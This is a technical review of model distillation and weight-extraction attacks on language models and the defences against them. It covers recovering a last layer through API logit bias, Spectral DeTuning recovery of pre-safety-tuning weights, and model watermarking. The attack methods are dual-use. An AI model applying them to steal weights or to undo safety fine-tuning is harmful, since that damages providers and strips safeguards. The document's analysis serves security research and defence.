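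The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint advisory on distillation in September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies base this judgement on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But scale shows how much data a company collected, and even a large amount of data may add little.

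The advisory's dates also contain an error. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek could not have queried either through any public service by mid-2025, and neither can have contributed to the original R1, which the advisory dates to early 2025. DeepSeek was still releasing new versions of V3 that autumn, so the error may be in the period rather than the list. Another list, of models that Moonshot used, includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download from OpenAI, so distilling it requires no fraudulent accounts. These problems don't refute the account of the campaigns, but they make the lists poor evidence of which models were trained on which others' outputs.

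The accused companies have said little in public. None of the three laboratories had replied when the trade publication TechInformed covered the February allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to those in the June letter. Javaheri and colleagues cite DeepSeek's paper on R1 in *Nature* as a rebuttal of similar allegations from 2025. In the controlled experiments, distillation helped most when combined with the student's own reinforcement learning, which suggests that it is one factor among several rather than the core of a model's ability. However, those experiments used models far smaller than the ones in dispute.

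### Detecting the queries

A provider can try to recognise an attacker by the pattern of requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. One such prompt is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest an attack. The three agencies recommend watching for accounts that use far more than their subscription suggests, or that reach their maximum usage as soon as they are opened.

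The resellers' networks are built to defeat this by spreading requests over many accounts and cloud platforms and replacing each account that a provider bans. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but the campaign still produced more than 13 million exchanges. Javaheri and colleagues consider detection across many queries the most promising defence, though they think existing systems mostly find campaigns after the fact.

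Measures against extraction also burden honest customers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because attackers often gained access through them. A start-up that has just launched a popular product would also show several of the agencies' warning signs.

### Hiding or altering the answers

Other defences reduce how much an attacker can learn from each answer. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full trace. Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, where they could compare summaries with full traces. After reinforcement learning, student models trained on approximate traces reconstructed from the summaries and answers did about as well as those trained on the original traces. A provider could remove more information, but a mathematician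 who asks for a proof needs the same steps as an attacker. Summaries are still useful for keeping passwords and other secrets in the hidden reasoning from leaking.

Antidistillation sampling, the method of Savani and colleagues, leaves the reasoning visible but changes the choice of words so that a student learns badly from it. The provider keeps a small proxy student with weights $\theta$ and computes $g$, the gradient of its error on some task. Moving the weights along $g$ makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider then samples each token $v$ with probability

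$$p(v) \propto \exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p_T(v) + \lambda\,\hat{\Delta}(v)\right), \qquad \hat{\Delta}(v) = \frac{\log p_P(v;\theta + \epsilon g) - \log p_P(v;\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $p_T$ and $p_P$ are the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities, $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls randomness, $\epsilon$ is a tiny step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. The score $\hat{\Delta}(v)$ is high if token $v$ becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse. To a first approximation, training on such a token also makes the proxy worse, because both effects depend on the same product of two gradients. The method can therefore score every possible token by running the proxy twice, without training it on each one.

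Suppose the teacher gives "so" a probability of 60% and "thus" 40%, and their scores are 0 and 5, respectively. At $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the factor for "thus" is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, and its probability rises to 52%. A reader would hardly notice one such change, but over a long chain of reasoning the changes add up and also cause errors in the teacher's own answers.

Savani and colleagues used a different model family for the real student than for the proxy, and the student was still harmed. At a setting where the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly, the student ended up worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature enough to do the same harm would have reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. Libon and colleagues describe the trade-off as a drop of about 20% in the teacher's accuracy for a drop of about 40% in the student's. All customers receive the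 altered answers, so honest customers also get less accurate ones.

The benefit of altering answers also shrinks when the attacker cleans up the answers or trains the student further. Altered answers often contain repetitive passages, and Libon and colleagues raised the student's accuracy markedly just by deleting them. They compare these defenses to protective perturbations for artists, which looked strong until someone tested them against simple countermeasures. Javaheri and colleagues altered the teacher at three strengths, which cut its performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two altered teachers nearly caught up with a student of the unaltered one. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm, and it left the teacher with little use. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that providers wouldn't accept even a 10% loss.

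The three agencies recommend a narrower version, in which a provider subtly alters responses only for suspected attackers. This spares most customers, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it and could not easily complain. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed a related measure that inserts descriptions of fake tools into the model's instructions.

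A provider can also refuse to answer questions in fields where copying would be especially dangerous. Javaheri and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's September report in which a rival developer tried to use Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking skills. Fable's safeguards against cybersecurity questions reportedly stopped the attempt. The same safeguards also block legitimate security researchers. Javaheri and colleagues consider this reasonable in cybersecurity, but few providers could accept blocking legitimate users in mathematics or ordinary programming.

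## Which hidden parameters can be computed exactly?

In two situations, an attacker can do more than train a surrogate and can calculate some of the original weights, up to rounding error. An attacker can use the scores that a closed language model gives to possible next tokens to recover its last layer, up to a change of coordinates. If a publisher releases several fine-tuned versions of a model, an attacker can use their weights to recover the model's weights from before fine-tuning.

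### Why the scores reveal the width

A language model's last layer turns the final hidden state $g$, a list of $h$ numbers, into one raw score for each of the $v$ tokens in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and $h$ is the model's hidden width. The layer is a matrix $W$ with $v$ rows and $h$ columns:

$$z = Wg, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's open-weight model LLaMA 7B, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. Each list of 32,000 logits is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 columns of $W$, so all the lists lie in a subspace of at most 4,096 dimensions.

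Suppose an attacker sends three prompts to a model with a five-token vocabulary and a hidden width of two. The prompts produce the hidden states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1), but the attacker sees only the three columns of logits.

| Token | True weights | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Recovered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.70, 0.53 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.46, 2.41 |
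| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.17, 2.94 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 6.94, −1.34 |
| E | −1, 1 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −3.24, 1.87 |

The third column of logits equals the second minus the first. A fourth prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two columns, because two numbers determine every hidden state. To find the width without inspecting the columns by eye, the attacker puts the logits in a matrix $Q$ and computes its singular value decomposition, $Q = U\Sigma V^\top$. The diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, here 9.49, 4.47 and 0. Two are above zero, so the width is two.

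The same decomposition gives the last layer. The first two columns of $U\Sigma$ are the recovered weights in the table, and they equal $WG$ for some invertible 2 by 2 matrix $G$. Multiplying by $G$ preserves every linear relation between tokens, so C is still the sum of A and B. The attacker cannot determine $G$ from the logits, because a model with last layer $WG$ and hidden states $G^{-1}g$ would produce the same logits.

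Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Rounding errors keep the surplus singular values slightly above zero, so the researchers estimated the width by finding the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. The estimate was within one of the true width for five models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model uses only 757 dimensions. With the best choice of $G$, the recovered weights had a typical error of 0.00003 to 0.0006, compared with about 0.02 for random weights.

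### Getting the logits from a restricted interface

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial interface that returned all the logits. Many interfaces returned the log-probabilities $\log p_i$ of the five most likely tokens. They also let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of particular tokens, for instance to block an unwanted word.

Together these two features reveal every logit. The attacker adds a large bias $B$ to four tokens, which lifts them into the top five beside the token $R$ that was likeliest without any bias. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log-probabilities that come back, then

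$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

If token $i$ has a bias of 20 and a log-probability of −1.2, and $R$ has a log-probability of −14.2, then token $i$'s unbiased logit is 7 below that of $R$. The attacker then moves on to the next four tokens. This gives only the differences between logits, but they are enough for the attack. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that probabilities have the same low-dimensional structure as logits. Subtracting the average log-probability from each one gives the logits minus their average, and these still span at most $h$ dimensions.

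With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one full set of logits takes 25,000 queries. Recovering the last layer of a model of width 4,096 this way takes about 100 million queries. Finding only the width takes about four million, because the attacker needs the logits of just over 4,096 tokens instead of all 100,000. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by using the biases to make the model repeat one token, so each query returned log-probabilities at several positions.

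Hiding the log-probabilities makes the attack require more queries but does not stop it. The attacker can raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, and the bias needed equals the difference between the token's logit and the highest logit. The best version of this search needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method that uses log-probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues also considered an interface that shows only the top token's log-probability and allows no bias except −1. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%. Lowering its logit by 1 removes about 0.6% of the total probability, so a top token at 50% rises to 50.3%. The size of the rise reveals the lowered token's probability, but such small differences are sensitive to rounding, and the recovered logits were much less precise.

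### What the attacks recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try the attack on five of its models as they stood in January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
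| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers recovered the last layer only for ada and babbage, to keep the other models' weights secure, and later deleted the data.

Finlayson and colleagues found the same weakness independently and applied it to another version of gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which suggests a width in that range. But they guess that the width is 4,096, because faulty outputs can only raise the estimate and widths are usually powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and two of the LLaMA models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. They also guess that the model has about seven billion active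 parameters, based on other models of width 4,096.

Knowing the last layer also lets an attacker get the full set of probabilities for a new prompt with fewer queries. In the five-token model, suppose a new prompt gives A a logit of 5 and B a logit of 2. The attacker can then use the recovered weights to calculate logits of 7 for C, 8 for D and −3 for E. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the number of queries per full set of probabilities from 20,000 to 800, which would help an attacker distil the model from its probabilities. The subspace also differs between models, so it can help identify a model.

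### The layers that stay hidden

The last layer holds a small share of a model's weights, about 2% (131 million) in LLaMA 7B. The attack cannot continue to the layer before it, because the calculation works only for a purely linear step and the earlier layers contain nonlinear steps. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way around this.

Older methods can recover every layer of a network almost exactly, but only for small networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. These methods need inputs that the attacker can vary continuously and high-precision outputs. A commercial language model accepts only tokens and rounds its outputs, and it contains components such as attention that the methods cannot handle. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies in theory whether an efficient algorithm can copy certain simpler language models by querying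 them. These include hidden Markov models, an early kind of statistical language model.

Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way to recover the last layer more precisely. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so very few choices of $G$ would turn the recovered matrix into one whose entries all fit that format. Searching for such a $G$ could in principle identify $W$ almost exactly, but the search is computationally hard in general.

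Carlini and colleagues found no immediate practical use for the layer they recovered, and Finlayson and colleagues doubt that knowing a model's width would help a competitor improve its own model. Distillation is far more useful for copying what a model can do.

### How providers changed their interfaces

In a blog post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues say they warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted queries that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. After OpenAI's change, a customer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that biases still influenced which token the model picked but no longer changed the reported log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were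 not vulnerable.

A provider could also disguise a model's width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding columns to the last layer and feeding them random noise too weak to noticeably affect the predictions.

Since then, the newest models have revealed less. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, still lists logit bias and up to 20 log-probabilities per position, though support varies by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop requests for log-probabilities unless they switch reasoning off, which they can do in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Support has also been erratic. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got a log-probability for the chosen token from several GPT-5 models but a server error when they asked for two or more alternatives.

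Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, as Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, but later withdrew them. When J_Kvt asked about this on Google's developer forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. The reply gave no reason, so the change may have nothing to do with extraction. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains that Claude's interface ignores requests for either feature when they come from software written for OpenAI's models.

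The original attack therefore no longer works directly on most of these models. It needs the logits of more than $h$ tokens, so even 20 log-probabilities per position are too few if OpenAI's logit biases still don't change the reported values. The slower search without log-probabilities remains possible wherever a provider supports logit bias, as OpenAI still does on some models. Reasoning would complicate that search, because the attacker has to measure thousands of logits for the same hidden state, and a model that writes a different chain of reasoning each time reaches a different state.

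The logits of the most likely tokens alone can leak information about the input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could predict attributes of an input that nobody had asked the model about. They did better than chance with only the top 20 logits and as few as 100 examples. These predictions reveal part of what a hidden state contains for one input, but none of the model's weights.

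### Recovering the weights from before fine-tuning

A publisher may fine-tune a model to make it safer and release only the result, assuming that nobody can reconstruct the original. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, show that this can fail when the publisher releases several versions made with LoRA. In each layer, LoRA adds to the original weight matrix $W$ a matrix $M_i$ of low rank $r$, meaning that all its columns are combinations of just $r$ of them. The public sees only the sum:

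$$W'_i = W + M_i, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

One version does not determine $W$, since subtracting any low-rank matrix gives a possible answer. Two versions don't either. Suppose their difference is

$$W'_1 - W'_2 = M_1 - M_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and both changes have rank one. Then $M_1$ could be $\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ or $\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$, and each choice implies a different $W$. Further versions narrow the choice, because a single $W$ has to be a low-rank change away from all of them.

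Horwitz and colleagues' method, Spectral DeTuning, starts with the average of the $n$ versions as its estimate $W^*$ and then repeats two steps:

$$M_i \leftarrow \mathrm{SVD}_r(W'_i - W^*), \qquad W^* \leftarrow \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(W'_i - M_i)$$

Here $\mathrm{SVD}_r$ keeps the $r$ largest singular values and sets the rest to zero. With five versions, the first difference $W'_1 - W^*$ contains 80% of the first version's own change, minus 20% of each other version's change. The largest singular values therefore come mostly from the first version's change. Subtracting each version's estimated change from that version gives a better average, which gives a better estimate of each change.

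The method works on each layer separately and needs no training data. It starts with rank one and raises the rank whenever progress stalls. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, raising the rank gradually brought over 95% of the layers to a squared error of about $10^{-16}$ or less, compared with under 40% when the method used the full rank from the start.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the method on models whose original weights are public, so they could check the results. Errors in the table are base-10 logarithms of the mean squared error, averaged over layers.

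| Original model | Versions used | LoRA rank | Error of a fine-tuned version | Error after averaging | Error after Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, an image classifier | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on example conversations | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned further on human preferences | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

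A score of −17.8 means that a typical weight is off by about one billionth. The Stable Diffusion versions came from Civitai, a public site where users share adapters, and were not made for the experiment. Pictures from the recovered model were almost identical to the original's, with an LPIPS distance of 0.009, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned versions. Recovering Mistral took less than five minutes on a cluster of ordinary graphics cards.

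An attacker who does not know the ranks can estimate them, because the difference between two versions has a rank of at most $r_i + r_j$. The same check reveals a version that came from a different original, because its difference from the others has full rank. Higher ranks make recovery harder. In two tests on the image classifier with the number of versions fixed, raising the rank from 8 to 32 worsened the error from −15.6 to −4.8 in one and from −15.8 to −9.6 in the other.

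Spectral DeTuning needs the full weights of every version, so it cannot attack a model behind a query interface. It also requires versions made with LoRA, because fine-tuning all the weights generally produces changes of much higher rank. In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no major model family whose publisher had released several versions aligned with LoRA, and they knew of no defence. A publisher cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. One who has not yet released anything could fine-tune all the weights for safety first and then make the LoRA versions from that model, so that the attack would recover only the safety-tuned weights.

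## How can an owner embed a mark in a generative model?

An owner can watermark a model before release so that copies carry evidence of their origin. The watermark can be in the weights, in the model's replies to secret inputs, or in everything the model produces. Its location determines what access the owner will later need to detect it.

### In the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, hid a message in the weights of an image classifier. The owner chooses one layer and averages its weights over the layer's filters to get a vector $w$. Averaging makes the order of the filters irrelevant, since a thief could shuffle them without changing what the network does. The key is a secret random matrix $X$ with one row per bit. To read bit $j$, the owner computes $\sum_i X_{ji} w_i$ and records a 1 if the result is zero or more. To write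 the message $b$, the owner adds a second term to the ordinary training loss $E_0$:

$$E = E_0 - \lambda \sum_j \big[b_j \ln y_j + (1-b_j)\ln(1-y_j)\big], \qquad y_j = \sigma\Big(\sum_i X_{ji} w_i\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The new term is small when every bit reads correctly.

Embedding a 256-bit message barely changed the classifier's error, which was 7.97% with the message and 8.04% without it. Large networks have many weight settings that perform about equally well, and the extra term in the training loss steers training towards one that also encodes the message. The full message survived fine-tuning and the removal of 65% of the weights. Storing each bit in a single weight instead raised the error to 8.21%.

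Ong, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Generative Adversarial Networks from Ambiguity Attacks*, extended weight watermarks to GANs. They store each bit as the sign of a scaling factor in the generator, partly because they had forged a second message under the earlier scheme. A small GAN holds 448 bits and a CycleGAN 5,248. But reading any of these messages requires access to the suspect model's weights.

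### In replies to secret triggers

For suspects behind an interface, Ong and colleagues train the generator to draw the owner's logo when it receives a secret kind of input. The key is a mask $b$ of zeros and ones and a constant $c$. Applying them to an ordinary latent code $z$ gives a trigger code

$$f(z) = z \odot b + c\,(1-b)$$

which keeps the numbers where the mask is 1 and replaces the others with $c$. The desired output $y_w$ is the picture the generator would have made from $z$, with the logo pasted on. Training then minimises

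$$L = L_{GAN} + \lambda\,\big(1 - \mathrm{SSIM}(G(f(z)),\, y_w)\big)$$

where $L_{GAN}$ is the generator's usual loss and SSIM measures the structural similarity of two pictures, with 1 for identical ones. To test a suspect, the owner submits trigger codes and compares the results with the expected pictures. For models that transform images, the trigger is a picture containing a patch of random noise.

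Ong and colleagues accept a similarity above 0.75 because the logo is then plainly recognisable. This threshold has no calculated false positive rate, although an unrelated generator is unlikely to draw somebody's logo. In practice, the check works only if the suspect service lets customers supply latent codes, which a service that takes only text prompts does not.

A language model's trigger can be ordinary text. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "pair-based" for methods that make a model memorise secret questions with fixed answers. Two well-known examples are called fingerprinting but are watermarks. Instructional Fingerprinting, by Xu and colleagues, uses random strings. In a typical set-up, the owner fine-tunes the model to give one secret reply to eight secret queries, and a suspect model fails the test if it gives that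 reply to any of them. Scalable Fingerprinting, by Nasery and colleagues, uses up to 1,024 natural questions with specific odd answers, such as "Deutsch" for the official language of Germany, and requires a minimum number of matches.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, tested both on three models with one to eight billion parameters, along with their own watermark, which biases the choice of words in French text. The table shows detection rates averaged over the three models.

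| Change to the model or its use | Instructional | Scalable | Bias in French text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sampling temperature | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Short system prompt added | 80% | 27% | 100% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Half the weights removed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on general questions or mathematics | 17% | 6% | 100% |

The developers of a competing method produced the figures for the two pair-based methods, using their own versions of each. Still, ordinary fine-tuning on public data, with no attempt to remove a watermark, usually erased the memorised pairs. An exact reply is fragile because a change to any of its first few tokens can change the rest. A provider can also easily notice and block random strings.

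### In every picture

A provider can add an invisible watermark to each picture after generating it, but this does not protect a model whose code is public. The original release of Stable Diffusion added its watermark this way, and a user could remove it by disabling one line of code. Researchers therefore began to build the watermark into the generator itself, first for GANs. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) and *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) applied similar strategies to diffusion models.

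Stable Signature changes only the image generator's decoder. The owner first trains two networks together, one that hides 48-bit messages in pictures and an extractor $W$ that reads them back. During training, the pictures are cropped, resized or compressed before they reach the extractor, so that it learns to read the messages despite these changes. The owner then discards the hiding network and picks a secret 48-bit signature $m$.

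Next comes the fine-tuning of the decoder. An ordinary photograph passes through the autoencoder's encoder to give a latent code $z$. The original decoder $D$ and the new decoder $D_m$ each turn it back into a picture, and training changes $D_m$ to minimise

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}\big(\sigma(W(D_m(z))),\, m\big) + \lambda\, L_{image}\big(D_m(z),\, D(z)\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the same penalty for wrong bits that Uchida and colleagues used. $L_{image}$ measures the visible difference between the two pictures. The extractor stays fixed, and gradients passed back through it train the decoder to produce pictures from which the extractor recovers $m$. A hundred steps on fewer than 500 images are enough, and they take about a minute on one graphics processor.

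Finding the watermark requires no special query. The owner takes any picture from the suspect service, runs the extractor on it, and counts how many of the 48 bits agree with $m$. If an unrelated picture gives 48 independent coin flips, the probability of at least $\tau$ matches is

$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{k=\tau}^{48} \binom{48}{k}$$

For $\tau = 41$, the sum counts the messages with at most seven wrong bits. There are 73,629,072 with exactly seven, 12,271,512 with six and 1,925,357 with five or fewer, which makes 87,825,941 out of about 281 trillion possible messages. An unrelated picture therefore has a chance of about 3 in 10 million of matching at least 41 bits.

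Repeated testing raises the risk. With $N$ independent comparisons, the probability of at least one false match is

$$1 - (1 - \mathrm{FPR})^N \approx N \cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

An owner who checks one picture from each of 1,000 innocent services at a threshold of 41 has about a 0.03% chance of accusing at least one of them. Picking the best match among many pictures from a single service raises the risk in the same way. To keep the overall risk below one in a million, the owner must raise the threshold to 44 for 1,000 comparisons and to 46 for 100,000.

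The formula for false matches assumes that the extractor's bits behave like independent, fair coin flips on unmarked pictures. At first they did not, and one bit came out as 1 for 95% of these pictures. Fernandez and colleagues added a final step that removes most of the bias and correlation. On unmarked generated pictures, the most biased bit then came out as 1 in 68% of cases, compared with 52% in a simulation with fair coins. When they checked ten random signatures against 1.4 million photographs, the share of false matches agreed well with the formula.

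That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the owner draws $m$ at random, each bit of the signature is a coin flip, so the formula gives the exact chance of matching any one unrelated picture, however biased the extractor is. But one signature may match many pictures at once. In an extreme case, the extractor would return the same 48 bits for every unmarked picture. A random signature would almost never match those bits, but one that did would match every unmarked picture. A test with ten signatures would probably miss this problem. An owner can guard against it by checking the chosen signature against many pictures from other generators before embedding it.

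The watermark reduces image quality only slightly. Fernandez and colleagues tested it on text-to-image generation, editing, filling in missing regions and enlarging pictures, and the Fréchet inception distance never worsened by more than 0.6. With a threshold that allowed one false match in a billion, they detected the watermark in 99% of unmodified pictures, 84% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their area, and 65% of pictures that had been cropped, brightened and JPEG-compressed.

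### In the statistics of text

A language model can carry a similar signal in its choice of words. In the common red–green scheme, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step, then adds a constant $\delta$ to the logits of the green ones. A thief who has the weights can skip this step, so the owner of an open-weight model has to train the bias into the weights. *OpenStamp* (2026) does this by modifying the last layer. Gloaguen and colleagues consider earlier watermarks of this kind not ready for use, because they lower text quality too much and fade under ordinary fine-tuning.

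Their own method limits the watermark to one domain, such as French. The original model with red–green biasing serves as the teacher, and the owner trains a copy of the model to imitate it on French text by minimising

$$L_{mark} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{p}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $\tilde{p}$ is the teacher's biased distribution for the next token and $p_\theta$ is the copy's. On other text, a second loss penalises any token to which the copy gives a higher probability than the original model does.

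To test a suspect, the owner asks 1,000 questions in French, with replies of up to 200 tokens, for about 20 cents at GPT-5 prices. The owner joins the replies, removes duplicate passages, and counts the green tokens $N_G$ among the remaining $n$. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each step, the test score is

$$z = \frac{N_G - 0.25\,n}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times n}}$$

A threshold of 4 corresponds to a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. To reach it, the owner would need 75 green tokens in a single 200-token reply, or 37.5%, but only 2,674 in 10,000 tokens, or just under 27%. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken the bias in each reply and still leave it detectable across 10,000 tokens. The watermark was still detectable every time after the researchers fine-tuned the models on French conversations, which should weaken it more than other training data would.

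The loss of quality is more disputed. Gloaguen and colleagues found almost no change in average benchmark scores, and on a French benchmark the largest model's score fell only from 0.64 to 0.63. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, repeated the experiment on that model and asked it to write stories in French. The average score given by a judge model fell from 7.76 to 3.73 out of 10. Perplexity, which is higher when the text is less predictable to another language model, rose from 4.63 to 28.27. The original evaluation had reported a different quantity, mean token entropy, as perplexity.

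The damage is unsurprising because the bias is so strong. With $\delta = 4$, each green token's odds against the red ones rise by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55. If all other tokens are red, a green token's probability rises from 1% to 36%. The effect hardly shows in multiple-choice questions, but a story has hundreds of words, and any of them could be an odd choice. A bias of 2 still more than doubled the perplexity, and a bias of 1 was too weak to detect reliably.

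Hwang and colleagues propose favouring only green tokens whose logits are close to that of the likeliest token. At many steps there is no such token and the model writes normally. They compared this with favouring randomly chosen green tokens that had the same total probability, so that the evidence was equally strong in both versions. Favouring the near-tied tokens raised perplexity by 2%, while favouring the random ones raised it by 11%. Any remaining loss of quality affects only French-speaking customers. The owner has to keep the original model to find the steps where the top tokens nearly tied. Detection also takes more text because the signal is sparser, but an owner who can send 1,000 queries does not need the mark to be detectable in a single paragraph, as ordinary text watermarks must be.

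### A different mark for each customer

An owner who supplies a model to many customers may also want to know which of them leaked it. Stable Signature can give each customer's decoder a different signature. The owner then attributes a leaked picture to the customer whose signature matches best, provided the match exceeds the threshold. Fernandez and colleagues trained 1,000 decoders and added unused signatures to simulate 100,000 customers. They identified the right customer for 98% of unmodified pictures and 40% of pictures with the combined edits, and never named the wrong one. Marking each copy takes a minute, so marking a million copies would take almost two years on one graphics processor.

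*OmniMark* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) avoids separate training for each customer. The owner trains one decoder with random signatures, together with small networks that convert a signature into factors for rescaling the decoder's weights. Making a new customer's copy then takes less than 100 milliseconds, so a million copies take about 28 hours. The customer receives an ordinary decoder, and the owner keeps the extractor. On one standard set of prompts, the Fréchet distance was 27.14 for OmniMark, 27.53 for Stable Signature and 26.71 without a watermark.

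Fei and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked decoders for 10,000 steps. Fernandez and colleagues had found that fine-tuning could hardly weaken Stable Signature without causing visible defects, but they had stopped at 1,600 steps. A version of OmniMark with more robust training resisted fine-tuning best. Each step of this training also adjusts the decoder so that the message remains readable at the nearby weights where it is hardest to read. The last two columns give the share of pictures that would pass each threshold if bit errors were independent.

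| Watermark after fine-tuning | Bits read correctly | At least 41 of 48 | At least 34 of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | 70% | 1% | 52% |
| OmniMark | 78% | 14% | 91% |
| OmniMark with robust training | 83% | 42% | 99% |
| None (unrelated picture) | 50% | 0.00003% | 0.3% |

Fei and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold to 34, which recovers most detections but raises the false positive rate almost ten-thousandfold. The resulting rate is too high to trace a leak to one of thousands of customers from a single picture. An owner who can query the suspect service could instead take a majority vote on each bit over many pictures, which works if the errors fall on different bits each time. The problem should also be rarer in practice than in the table, because people who adapt an image generator to a new style usually train its denoiser, which leaves the decoder and its watermark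 unchanged.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, use secret triggers instead, so their method also works for language models and classifiers. The model contains one LoRA branch for each bit of the signature, and the owner trains every branch in a clean version $B_i$ and a marked version $\tilde{B}_i$. The marked version responds to its own trigger, for instance by answering "Yes." whenever a prompt contains a certain string. A customer with signature $s$ receives the weights

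$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \omega_i\big[(1-s_i)\,B_i A + s_i\,\tilde{B}_i A\big]$$

where $W_0$ is the base model, $A$ is a matrix that all branches share, and a small routing network sets the weights $\omega_i$ for each input. Assembling a copy takes 4.43 milliseconds. A further loss keeps the two versions of each branch alike on ordinary inputs. Without it, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 78% to 69%. With it, ordinary performance changed by less than one percentage point for classifiers and language models, and more than 99% of the bits survived fine-tuning.

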